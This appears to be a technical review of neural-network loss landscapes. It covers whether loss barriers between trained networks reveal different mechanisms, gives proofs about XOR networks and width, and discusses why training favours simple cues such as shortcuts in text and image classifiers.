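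Lubana and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified network whose output is the plain average of its ReLU units. If two such networks have zero loss all along the straight line between them, the output for each training example must stay constant along that line. Each hidden unit's contribution is either a straight line or a line with one upward bend where the unit switches on or off. Upward bends can't cancel one another, so no unit can switch on or off along the line, and matched units must be on for the same training examples. Lubana and colleagues then argue that networks using attributes of different complexity have units that switch on for different shares of the examples. No reordering of the units can match them, so the straight line between the networks must cross a barrier.

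The proof shows, in a simple case, that two networks with different mechanisms have a barrier between them. The paper presents this as verifying the conjecture, but it is the converse of the conjecture, which is that a barrier implies different mechanisms. The proof leaves open whether two networks with the same mechanism might also have a barrier between them.

Two models can use different mechanisms without a loss barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a linear model, y = Wx. If two weight settings both give the right answer on every training example, so does any average of them. Suppose, for instance, a model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, and x1 and x2 both equal the target throughout the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only x1 and the weights (0, 1) use only x2. Every point on the line between them has zero training loss, because (1 − t)·x1 + t·x2 equals the target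 whenever x1 and x2 do. But on the conflict input x1 = 1, x2 = −1, the first setting outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

They expect such exceptions to be mainly theoretical and to require mechanisms of similar complexity. They reason that training tends to pick up all equally simple attributes at once, so two networks that use different ones should be rare.

But milder versions do occur in trained networks. *Flat oceans* (2026) studied small digit classifiers that share the first part of their training and then see the data in different orders. The loss and error along the straight line between two of them could stay low while the outputs changed appreciably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, also cautions that two networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

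### The same pattern in text classifiers

Independently, at around the same time, Juneja and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classify text. They compared copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, each fine-tuned on one of three tasks. The copies for a task were not steered towards different mechanisms and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, in most cases, the starting weights of the final layer.

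The main task was MNLI, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A network can do quite well on it by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. That shortcut fails on a pair like "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The diagnostic set HANS contains many such pairs, which serve as conflict inputs because word overlap and meaning lead to different answers.

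Juneja and colleagues clustered the networks by *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between two networks. They used ordinary validation data for this, not the diagnostic results. The other two tasks were QQP, where the network judges whether two questions are duplicates, and CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. QQP's diagnostic set has questions with scrambled word order, and CoLA's has sentences from different linguistics papers.

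| Task and score | Networks | Ordinary score, larger cluster | Ordinary score, smaller cluster | Diagnostic score, larger cluster | Diagnostic score, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 100 | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP (F1) | 100 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 48 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the 12 networks in the smaller cluster were almost as accurate as the rest on ordinary data but much worse on the diagnostic pairs. Juneja and colleagues describe them as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, while the larger cluster takes some account of syntax. Both clusters still rely on the word-overlap shortcut. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 0.5, but even the larger cluster scored 0.301, so its networks usually gave the answer that word overlap suggests.

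The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the diagnostic gap is only 0.012, and the ordinary score tracks the convexity gap better than the diagnostic score does. Juneja and colleagues accept that the scrambled questions may not capture what separates the clusters. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single network, which happened to generalise better than all the others.

Aligning the units with the methods from *Git Re-Basin* left their order unchanged. That isn't surprising for networks that all started from the same pretrained weights, and it makes differences in unit order an unlikely explanation for the barriers. Low-loss curves between the two MNLI clusters were easy to find, as they were for image classifiers, but networks along these curves generalised worse to the diagnostic pairs than the networks at the ends.

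When Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, the barriers were of similar size but the networks formed no clear clusters. The networks also did much better on the diagnostic pairs. Some of those barriers may reflect differences in mechanism that the diagnostic set doesn't measure. If they don't, they count against the conjecture.

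### Barriers with other causes

A barrier that remains after alignment does not always mean that two networks use different mechanisms. Networks trained in the same way on the same data should seldom differ in mechanism, yet they often have such a barrier. *BUMP* reports large barriers after alignment between ResNet-20 networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, both at the standard width and at twice that width. The near-zero barriers in *Git Re-Basin* came from networks 16 to 32 times wider than standard.

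This is close to the control that the box experiment lacks, but the comparison is rough because ResNet-18 is wider than ResNet-20. The standard-width networks might use different cues from one another, since nobody tested whether they do. But the images and their cues are the same at every width, and a simpler explanation is that narrow networks are hard to align because a unit in one network may have no close match in the other.

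*BUMP* is named after peaks in test accuracy, which have little to do with barriers. In networks 16 times the standard width, mixing in 10% of an aligned partner raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points over the original network. Moving the same fraction of the way towards random weights gave no gain. The effect is consistent but tiny, and it doesn't affect the argument about mechanisms.

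Small differences in training can produce a barrier. Hepburn and colleagues started two copies of a network from the same weights and trained each on a random half of the data, with equal numbers of every class and the same sequence of random choices. With small batches of 32 images, barriers appeared in every type of network except those with a single hidden layer. Larger batches or smaller training steps partly removed them. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 contain practically the same cues, so these barriers are poor evidence of a difference in mechanism. But networks that shared a basin tended to make the same mistakes more often, which suggests that a barrier gives some information about how the networks' answers differ.

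Two networks may also have no barrier between them only because they shared their early training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) trained copies of ResNet-20 together for a while, then gave each its own order of the data. The copies ended up linearly connected if the shared period was long enough, and that period could be short compared with the whole of training.

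These results make the conjecture doubtful as a general rule for networks of ordinary width, at least with current alignment methods. A barrier is a reason to run the counterfactual tests, but it can't replace them.

### Paths between independently trained networks

The evidence for curved paths has become stronger, although some of the early results were weaker than they looked. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two widely used methods from 2018. The released code for one of them, which fits curves, used the same random seed in every run by default, so anyone who ran it twice to get two networks got near-copies. When Tian and colleagues changed the seed and tried to connect two independent VGG-16 networks, the training loss on the curve rose above 1.15. The other method, AutoNEB, relaxes a chain of points.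 In four runs with its standard settings, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65. For comparison, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3.

Their own method moves one group of layers at a time, usually beginning with those nearest the input:

1. Move the chosen layers a small step towards the destination network.
2. Rescale their weights to restore the original spread, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them.
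3. Train briefly until the training loss is low again, then rescale once more.
4. Repeat thousands of times, adding further layers in stages until the whole network has moved.

Tian and colleagues connected at least ten pairs of networks for each of three main architectures on CIFAR-10, using paths along which the training loss stayed below 0.1. They also found paths for several other architectures. For ResNet-18, the highest loss was about 0.04, and extra tuning brought it below 0.006. Finding a single ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on a fast processor. They also checked the straight segments between neighbouring points on several paths, and the loss stayed low there.

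Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to connect one pair of image generators and one pair of small networks that match pictures with captions. They had to move the layers in a different order and use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The search failed to keep the loss low with plain gradient descent, so someone who had tried only that might have concluded that the networks were disconnected.

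These results make it more plausible that ordinary trained networks lie in a single connected region of low loss. Tian and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and note that no existing theory establishes it for networks like theirs. The next section covers a theorem that guarantees a path under certain conditions on width.

The new paths don't settle any questions about mechanisms, because neither team ran counterfactual tests along them. In a result similar to the one for the text classifiers, the test loss rose between the ends of the ResNet-18 paths while the training loss stayed low, so the networks in the middle fitted the training images but generalised worse. Lubana and colleagues used a version of the older curve-fitting method, and that method's failures are a reason to repeat the box experiment with pairs that definitely began from different weights.

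### Can one basin hold two algorithms?

An online essay, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, disputes the idea that each mechanism has its own basin. Its main example is *grokking*, in which a small network trained on modular addition first memorises the training examples and only much later learns to add pairs it hasn't seen. The essay rejects the explanation that the network settles into a memorising basin, drifts around, and eventually reaches another basin where it adds properly.

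But when Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of such a network, they found that the parts needed for general addition begin to form almost at the start of training. For a long time these parts contribute little to the output, which still comes mostly from memorised answers. The network develops both algorithms, memorisation and general addition, in the same weights while the loss falls, and the visible shape of the loss landscape reflects whichever one currently affects the loss more.

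A commenter replied that every mixture of the two algorithms is a separate solution. On this view, a basin is a set of weight settings that all run exactly the same algorithm and differ only by internal symmetries. The network would enter a different basin each time it gained or lost a mechanism, so it would pass through dozens of basins during training and never be in two at once.

The linear model from earlier tests both positions. With weights (1 − t, t), the loss is zero for every t, so by the straight-line definition there is only one basin. The two ends of the line use different inputs, and the points between them use both. The objection is therefore correct, at least for this model. The reply is also correct that the mixtures are different solutions, because the output on the conflict input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 is 1 − 2t, which changes with t. But if each mixture has its own basin, there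 are infinitely many basins with no barriers between them, and no measurement of the loss could find their edges. The reply makes basins match algorithms by definition. That may be useful in theory, but it gives up the main practical advantage of basins, which is that you can detect them without already knowing the mechanism.

The grokking example is less decisive than the linear one because it describes the route that training takes, which is curved. To show that the memorising and adding networks share a basin in the straight-line sense, someone would have to save a network from the memorising phase, interpolate linearly between it and the final one, and find no loss barrier. The essay doesn't report such a test. If there were a barrier, grokking would be another case of different mechanisms joined by a curve, like the networks trained with and without the box.

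Neither outcome would contradict the conjecture, which applies only to networks with a barrier between them. But the objection counts against a stronger claim that another commenter read into the two connectivity papers, namely that networks share a basin if and only if they generalise in the same way. The "if" half is close to the conjecture, and the linear model refutes the "only if" half.

Mixtures also occur in larger networks, such as the ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers that could use both the box and the photograph. Juneja and colleagues found a gradual version of this among their text classifiers. Networks nearer the edge of the better cluster behaved a little more like those in the worse one.

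## Why a network with few units must choose

The XOR networks A and B are small enough for a proof that they are disconnected, which a failed search for a connecting path can't show. The proof starts from the signs of their outgoing weights.

### Every path from A to B crosses a barrier

Here are the two networks again:

A(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

B(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

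A's outgoing weights are 1 and 1, and B's are 1 and −2. On any continuous path from A to B, one outgoing weight must go from 1 to −2, so it passes through zero. (Listing B's units in the other order only changes which weight this is.) When the weight is zero, its unit has no effect on the output, and the network acts as a single ReLU unit.

A single unit cannot compute XOR, and its loss is at least 0.25 whatever its weights. A unit is *on* at an input if its output there is positive, and *off* otherwise. There are three cases.

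- If the remaining outgoing weight is zero or negative, the output never rises above 0. The errors on (1,0) and (0,1) are then at least 1 each, for a loss of at least 0.5.
- If the weight is positive but the unit is off at (1,0) or (0,1), the output there is 0 where the target is 1. That error alone gives a loss of 0.25.
- If the weight is positive and the unit is on at both points, call the sum of its two outputs there s. What goes into a ReLU unit is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant, so its values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as its values at (1,0) and (0,1). The ReLU step can only raise a value, so the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1), where the target is 0, add up to at least s. The four squared errors then total at least s²/2 + (2 − s)²/2, which is never less than 1. The loss is again at least 0.25.

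So every path from A to B passes through a network whose loss is at least 0.25, the loss from always answering one half. One path never exceeds that loss. First, A's second unit fades out, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.25. While that unit has no effect, its incoming weights and bias change to those of B's second unit. Then the first unit's weight on x2 rises from −1 to 1, turning relu(x1 − x2) into relu(x1 + x2), while the second unit's outgoing weight falls from 0 to −2 at the same rate. During this last step, the network is wrong only on (0,1), and the loss stays at or below 0.25 until it reaches 0.

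The lowest possible barrier between A and B is therefore exactly 0.25, so they are disconnected in the strict sense. The barrier of 0.531 on the straight line depended on the scale of the weights, but this one doesn't, because rescaling a unit never changes the sign of its outgoing weight.

### No compromise with two units

A two-unit network also cannot mix the mechanisms. We can see this from the output at (0.5, 0.5) of any two-unit network with zero loss, not just A or B. The outgoing weights of such a network must either both be positive or have opposite signs.

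Suppose both output weights are positive. Both units must then be off at (0,0) and (1,1), because nothing could cancel a positive contribution there. Each unit's input is zero or less at those two points, and so also at (0.5, 0.5), which lies halfway between them. The output at (0.5, 0.5) is therefore 0, as it is for A.

If the signs differ, the unit with the positive weight must be on at (1,0) and (0,1). The point (0.5, 0.5) is also halfway between these two points. There the positive unit contributes exactly the average of its contributions at (1,0) and (0,1), while the negative unit subtracts at most the average of what it subtracts at them. Since the output is 1 at both points, it is at least 1 at (0.5, 0.5), and exactly 1 for B.

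So a two-unit network that solves XOR must output either 0 or at least 1 at this point.

Two minima can be disconnected and still use the same mechanism. For example, A is disconnected from the copy of A with its units swapped. As long as both outgoing weights are positive and the loss is zero, each unit is on at exactly one of (1,0) and (0,1). The first unit is on at (1,0) in A and at (0,1) in the swapped copy, and it can't switch between them without leaving one of the points with no unit on. Changing the sign of an outgoing weight along the way would require crossing the barrier of 0.25.

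### A third unit opens a path

On the best two-unit path, the loss rose because nothing covered (0,1) during the changeover. A third unit fixes this. Let u run from 0 to 2, with these units:

- Unit 1: relu(x1 + (u − 1)·x2), with outgoing weight 1
- Unit 2: relu(x2 − x1), with outgoing weight 1 until u = 1, and 2 − u after that
- Unit 3: relu(x1 + x2 − 1), with outgoing weight −u

At u = 0 this network is A with unit 3 idle, and at u = 2 it is B with unit 2 idle. The table shows what each unit adds to the output.

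| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1), u up to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1), u from 1 | u − 1 | 2 − u | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | u | 0 | −u | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), not in training | u/2 | 0 | 0 | u/2 |

The loss stays at zero along the whole path, while the output at (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0 to 1. The networks in between mix the two mechanisms. At u = 1, for inputs between 0 and 1, the network outputs max(x1, x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1), which depends on both the sum and the difference of the inputs.

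This path has a corner at u = 1. On the straight line between the same two ends, unit 2 fades out too early, so the output at (0,1) dips to 0.5 and the loss peaks at 0.0625. The two networks are still in separate basins by the straight-line definition, but the path with the corner now connects them.

Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape*, prove that the same threshold holds for a simpler family. Their networks take a single number as input and have no biases, so each hidden unit is on either for positive inputs or for negative ones. The best fit has one slope on each side of zero, which requires at least two units. With exactly two, the solutions form two separate pieces, depending on which unit handles which side. From three units onwards, all the solutions are connected. A mild penalty on large weights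 shrinks the two pieces to isolated points, but the solutions are still connected with three units. As with A and its swapped copy, the two pieces contain the same function with the units in a different order.

### Room for both mechanisms

With four hidden units, going from A to B takes no ingenuity:

1. Put A in units 1 and 2, and leave units 3 and 4 idle, with outgoing weights of zero.
2. Give the idle units the incoming weights and biases of B's units, which doesn't affect the output.
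3. Lower the outgoing weights of A's units to zero while bringing those of B's units to their full values at the same rate.

During the third step, the output is (1 − t)·A + t·B, with t going from 0 to 1. A and B agree on every training point, so the mixture is also correct on those points. At (0.5, 0.5), it outputs t.

The same method works for any two mechanisms that one network has room for side by side. In a deep network, they can run in parallel through all the layers and meet only at the output. The mechanisms don't have to fit the data perfectly. For squared error and cross-entropy, the loss of an average of two outputs is at most the average of their losses, so shifting the output weights never creates a barrier.

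Having room for both mechanisms is sufficient but not necessary. A and B use four units in total, but three were enough because unit 1 served both mechanisms. It started as A's relu(x1 − x2) and ended as B's relu(x1 + x2). The mechanisms of two image classifiers could share much more, such as units that detect edges.

The recipe begins with idle units, but training usually spreads the work over all of them, so a trained network must first be compressed into fewer active units. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, includes this step in a proof for networks with one hidden layer, a limit on the incoming weights and a penalty on the outgoing ones. The path compresses each network, sets the freed units to match a small reference network, and then shifts the output weights to those units. Since both networks can be moved to the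 same reference network, the two paths together connect them.

Any barrier on this path comes from what the compression loses or from the reference network's own loss. For networks close to the best possible loss, Baturin proves that the barrier shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(n+1)), where m is the number of hidden units and n the number of inputs. With two inputs, halving this bound takes eight times as many units. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it takes 2^3073 times as many, so the guarantee is of no practical use for photographs. Actual barriers can be far lower than the bound. In small experiments on 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 hidden units, the best path between each pair rose at most about 0.00002 above the reference level.

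### Connecting copies of one solution

A well-known theorem needs only one extra unit per layer, but it connects reordered copies of one solution rather than different mechanisms. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start from the smallest network that reaches zero loss and assume that it has only one solution, apart from reordering its units. If the network has one hidden layer of r units, they can be ordered in r! ways, which gives r! isolated solutions (24 for four units). Adding one unit joins all of them into a single connected set.

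The extra unit works like the empty square in a sliding puzzle. While its outgoing weight is zero, you can give it the same incoming weights as any other unit. You then gradually transfer that unit's outgoing weight to it, keeping the sum of the two outgoing weights constant. This leaves the old unit idle and available for the next move. A series of these moves can put the units in any order without changing the output at any point. In a deeper network, one extra unit in each hidden layer does the same.

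Training can still have trouble finding the solutions the theorem describes. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a fixed four-unit network, then trained larger networks to reproduce it from 50 random starting points each. Networks with 45 hidden units consistently reached the lowest loss. Networks with five units did so in only a fraction of the runs, even though they already had the one extra unit.

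Şimşek and colleagues connect the failures to saddle points, where the loss is locally flat but can still fall in some direction. Each saddle of a smaller network reappears many times in a larger one. When the smallest network that can solve the task is already large, and the network being trained is only slightly wider, these copies far outnumber the pieces that make up the set of solutions. In a much wider network, the pieces outnumber the copies.

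All the networks that this theorem connects compute the same function. XOR doesn't meet the theorem's main assumption, because A and B both solve the task with the minimum of two units and neither is a reordering of the other. Şimşek and colleagues also prove that, for certain smooth activation functions, the connected set contains every zero-loss network if the data covers all possible inputs. Such data leaves no unlabelled point like (0.5, 0.5) where two mechanisms could give different outputs. Şimşek and colleagues exclude ReLU networks because of rescaling, and they mention a finite dataset that Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed in 2019, on which ReLU networks have separate solutions even with more units than they need.

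### How much width guarantees a path

Lubana and colleagues claim that enough spare weights guarantee a low-loss path between two networks, and suggest that one extra unit per layer could be enough. They base this claim on an earlier proof of connectivity. Because that proof doesn't depend on how the data is distributed, they reason that it must also hold when one network relies on background and the other on shape.

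But if a proof for one extra unit assumes a single solution up to reordering, it excludes different mechanisms, so it can't show that they are connected. The path between A and B does show that they need only one extra unit.

A different theorem supports the claim, but it requires a much wider network. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves that if the first hidden layer has at least N + 1 units, where N is the number of training examples, then any two networks with a loss below a given level are joined by a path that stays below it. An earlier version, *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), needed 2N units.

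The number N + 1 comes from the fact that each hidden unit produces a list of N numbers, one for each training example, so with N + 1 units, at least one list must be a weighted sum of the others. You can transfer that unit's outgoing weights to the others without changing the output on any training example, which leaves it idle. You can then make it a copy of a unit in the other network. You repeat this until the two first layers match, and then deal with the layers above. None of these steps depends on which cues the networks use, so the theorem also covers networks that use different mechanisms.

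The proof also requires that the layers get narrower after the second and that a unit's output strictly increase with its input. Plain ReLU doesn't strictly increase because it is flat below zero, but variants with a small slope there do. With a single hidden layer, the proof never uses the strict-increase condition, so it also applies to the XOR networks. XOR has four training points, so with five hidden units all zero-loss solutions are connected.

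CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem requires a first layer of 50,001 units. It also assumes that every unit in a layer receives input from the whole layer below, which isn't true of ResNet-18 or VGG-13. So Lubana and colleagues' general claim is right for some very wide networks, but this theorem doesn't explain the curved paths they found between real image classifiers.

Nguyen also shows that N units can be too few. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign of a determinant, a number that is zero only when the units' outputs on certain examples are not independent. Any path between a network and its swapped copy must therefore include a point where the determinant is zero and the network can no longer fit the labels. The argument requires as many independent label vectors as there are hidden units. Labels for ten classes provide at most ten, so the argument doesn't apply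 to, for example, a ten-class network with 512 hidden units and 50,000 images.

Less width is enough if you want to connect only the solutions that training finds. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) bounds the loss along a path between two such solutions. The bound depends on how well smaller networks inside the full one can perform the task after further training. These smaller networks take their input from at least half the units of a layer. The widths can then grow more slowly than the number of training examples. This is close to the idea of having room for both mechanisms, since half the layer can perform the task while the other half changes.

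Some evidence from ordinary image classifiers suggests that small ones are harder to connect. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many widths and batch sizes, with five runs for each combination. They fitted curves between the trained networks, each curve having one adjustable set of weights. Networks that were narrow for the task could remain poorly connected even when each had a low training loss and lay in a flat region. Failing to find a low-loss curve is weaker evidence than the proof for A and B.

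### Paths that training cannot follow

Even where a low-loss path exists, training may be unable to take it. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For each hidden unit, gradient flow keeps one quantity constant:

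(sum of squared incoming weights, including the bias) − (sum of squared outgoing weights)

If the network has a single output and this quantity is negative for some unit, that unit's outgoing weight can never reach zero. If it did, the quantity would be a sum of squares, which can't be negative. So the weight keeps its sign throughout training.

For B's second unit, the quantity is 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1, so gradient flow can never make its outgoing weight positive, regardless of what new data you train on or how many other units you add. For each of A's units, the quantity is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so their outgoing weights can change sign.

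Nurisso and colleagues tested this on a network with two hidden units and no biases, which had to learn −(x1 + x2) for inputs between 0 and 1. Learning this function requires at least one negative outgoing weight. When both outgoing weights started positive and neither could change sign, the network never learned the function. When they changed the starting weights so that one unit's outgoing weight could change sign, that weight turned negative and the network learned the function.

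They also trained networks to classify breast tumours, with 100 random starts for each setting. With nine hidden units, the average test loss was 0.27 if all nine were free to change sign and 0.69 if none were, which is the loss from giving both classes equal probability. With 256 units, the loss was still 0.69 if none were free, but it was 0.19 if half were free, the same as if all were.

This obstruction is probably rare in practice. Common ways of choosing the starting weights seldom produce stuck units in wide networks. Larger training steps, the Adam optimiser and a penalty on large weights each break the conservation rule. A network with one hidden layer and several inputs and outputs doesn't have the problem. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, extended the analysis to feed-forward ReLU networks of any layout. They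 found that the obstruction can arise only if some hidden unit has just one incoming or just one outgoing connection.

### Can a narrow network leave only one solution?

You might hope to make a network so narrow that only the mechanism you want fits. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue for something like this, which they call forced uniqueness, in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They want *compositional* solutions, in which each part of the task has its own units. They argue that essentially one solution remains at one particular width and depth, so every training run that fits the data must end there.

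Having few units forces a network to settle on one mechanism but doesn't determine which one. XOR, for example, needs at least two hidden units, and two are enough for either a difference-based or a sum-based solution. The 1,000 training runs by Theiss and colleagues produced the two kinds in similar numbers.

The argument also fails on the task that Do and colleagues use to test it. The input is three numbers, c1, c2 and c3, each 0 or 1, which switch three striped patterns on or off. The target is the sum of the patterns that are on. A compositional network gives each pattern its own hidden unit. But three units could instead compute c1 + c2, c2 + c3 and c3 + c1. The output layer can recover c1 by adding the first and third sums, subtracting the second and halving the result, and it can recover c2 and c3 in the same way. This network also has zero loss, although each of its units responds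 to two patterns. It needs only three units per layer, so it fits within the six that Do and colleagues identify as the width that forces a compositional solution.

Their own numbers don't support uniqueness either. If only compositional solutions were left at the supposedly ideal size, the share of low-loss weight settings that are compositional would be close to 1. They calculate that this share is at most 0.0026 for three patterns and 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for ten.

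They trained ten networks at each combination of width and depth, and the share of compositional solutions peaked near the predicted size. They describe their plot of these results as a placeholder for a larger set of runs. If the peak holds up, it would show that training favours compositional solutions at that size, but not that other solutions no longer exist there.

### Network size and the variety of solutions

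If small networks settle on one of several solutions more or less by chance, small networks trained from different starting weights should differ from one another more than large ones do. Huang and Rajan (2026) report such a pattern in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. The four tasks included remembering a value across a delay and tracking a position from a series of movements.

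Huang and Rajan compared networks trained on the same task by their weights (allowing for reordered units), how their internal activity unfolded over time, and their answers on sequences twice as long as those in training. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures. Training usually changes the internal representations of wider networks less, so Huang and Rajan adjusted the set-up to keep the amount of change constant. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues found that the outputs of separately trained image classifiers also became more alike as width increased.

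These results fit the capacity argument but don't test it directly, because neither team measured which cues the networks used. Large networks could be alike because they all use several mechanisms, or because they all use the same shortcut. Capacity also can't be the only influence on how much networks differ. Huang and Rajan found that networks became more alike under penalties that push weights towards zero or restrict activity to a few dominant patterns, even though such penalties limit what a network can compute.

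A two-unit network can't hold both A and B because it has too few units, but networks with plenty of units often use only one mechanism too. Lubana and colleagues' networks for the synthetic task had 512 hidden units, yet they relied on the simple attribute alone when both it and the banded attribute predicted the class.

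## How to predict which mechanism training picks

Three measurements, all possible before the main training run, go a long way towards predicting which cue a network with units to spare will use:

1. How well each cue predicts the label. Count the share of training examples that the best rule using only that cue would get right.
2. How easily a network can extract each cue. Make versions of the training data in which only one cue predicts the label, then find how small a network, or how few examples, it takes to learn that cue.
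3. How much data there is, and especially how many training examples set the cues against each other.

When two cues are equally accurate, a network usually relies on the one that is easier to extract. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. When the easier cue is less accurate, the network's choice depends on the difference in ease, the difference in accuracy, and the amount of data.

### The same preferences in three architectures

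When Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on images in which every cue predicted the label, all three types of network relied most on colour on DSprites. The ResNet relied next on scale, then shape, then orientation. On UTKFace, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no single cue dominated as colour did on DSprites.

Removing the dominant cue made the next one dominant. On DSprites, scale became dominant when colour varied at random, and on UTKFace, gender replaced ethnicity. The remaining cues kept their order. So a classifier trained to recognise age from faces in which age and ethnicity are correlated will probably rely heavily on ethnicity.

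### Measuring volume and flatness

Training may favor some cues because more solutions in weight space use them. To test this, Scimeca and colleagues needed networks that followed each cue, including the cues that ordinary training avoids. To get a network that followed orientation, for example, they trained it on all combinations of cues with orientation as the label. They made three kinds of measurement on these ResNets.

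They first moved each network's weights by a random amount, retrained it for 50 passes on images whose cues all agree, and checked which cue it now followed. Networks that started near a colour solution went back to colour even after large moves. Networks that started near the other solutions increasingly ended up following colour as the moves got larger, and orientation gave way soonest. By this measure the order was colour, shape, scale, orientation, which is the order of preference with shape and scale swapped. On UTKFace the order matched the preferences, but the retrained networks didn't settle on a clear cue. (Scimeca and colleagues call the region they measured a "basin of attraction". It is the set of starting weights from which training reaches a given kind of solution, and has nothing to do with barriers on straight lines.)

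They also fitted low-loss curves between networks that relied on different cues. Along the curve from colour to orientation, the networks relied on colour until close to the orientation end, then switched quickly to orientation. This is consistent with colour solutions occupying more volume, but the length of one curve is a poor estimate of volume in a parameter space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

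Their third measurement was *curvature*, how steeply the loss rises around a solution. They averaged the rise in loss over 100 random directions at a small distance ε and divided by ε². On DSprites, the loss rose fastest around orientation solutions, as expected if training favors flat regions. On UTKFace, it rose fastest around gender solutions, even though training favored gender over age.

Curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled. For example, rescaling XOR network A by a factor of 10 makes the loss curve 100 times more sharply in the direction of each outgoing weight. Flatness is therefore a less reliable guide than the other two measurements.

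### The argument from descriptive complexity

Scimeca and colleagues explain the abundance of colour solutions by their low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. It can't be calculated in general, so they used a substitute, the number of weights in the smallest ResNet that could learn a cue with less than 1% training error. Ranking the cues from fewest weights to most gives exactly the ResNet's order of preference. Colour took 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, since even the largest network they tried couldn't learn it fully.

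The argument then relies on an earlier theoretical result. If you choose a network's weights at random, the probability that it computes a function f is at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower this limit by a factor of about 1,000. Solutions that use complex cues must therefore be rare, and training is more likely to end at one of the many solutions that use a simple cue.

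The formula gives only an upper limit, so it shows that complex functions are rare but not that any particular simple function is common. It also describes weights chosen at random, whereas training starts in one region and moves downhill from there. Training might therefore favour simple cues for reasons unrelated to how many solutions use them.

### Three explanations and how to test them

One alternative explanation is that networks learn simple cues first. Another is that a simple cue may give large margins with small weights. With labels of +1 and −1, the *margin* on an example is the label times the network's output, so a correct answer has a positive margin that grows as the output moves further from zero. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by enlarging the margins.

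| Explanation | Why the simple cue wins | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | More weight settings fit the data with this cue | Weights drawn at random, keeping only those that fit the data, show the same preference |
| Speed | Training learns it first, which leaves little error to drive the learning of other cues | The preference weakens if the simple cue appears only later in training |
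| Margin | It gives large margins with small weights | The preference weakens under a loss that doesn't reward large margins |

All three could be true at once, or matter at different stages of training. The evidence on volume is indirect, but proofs and experiments bear directly on speed and margins.

### Simple cues that win despite being less accurate

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used data much like Lubana and colleagues' synthetic task, but with one single-threshold input and 249 banded ones. Each input alone could predict the label perfectly. Networks with 2,000 hidden units used only the single-threshold input. Randomising all the banded inputs together did not change how well the networks told the classes apart, while randomising the single-threshold input reduced them to guessing.

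They found the same with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In another experiment, the simple input was right only 95% of the time, while every banded input (now with seven bands) was still always right. The networks kept using the simple input and scored about 94% to 95% on new data. They had enough data to do better, since networks trained on the banded inputs alone reached 100%. The networks that used the simple input scored 98% or more on the training data, so they must have memorised many of the examples where that input was wrong.

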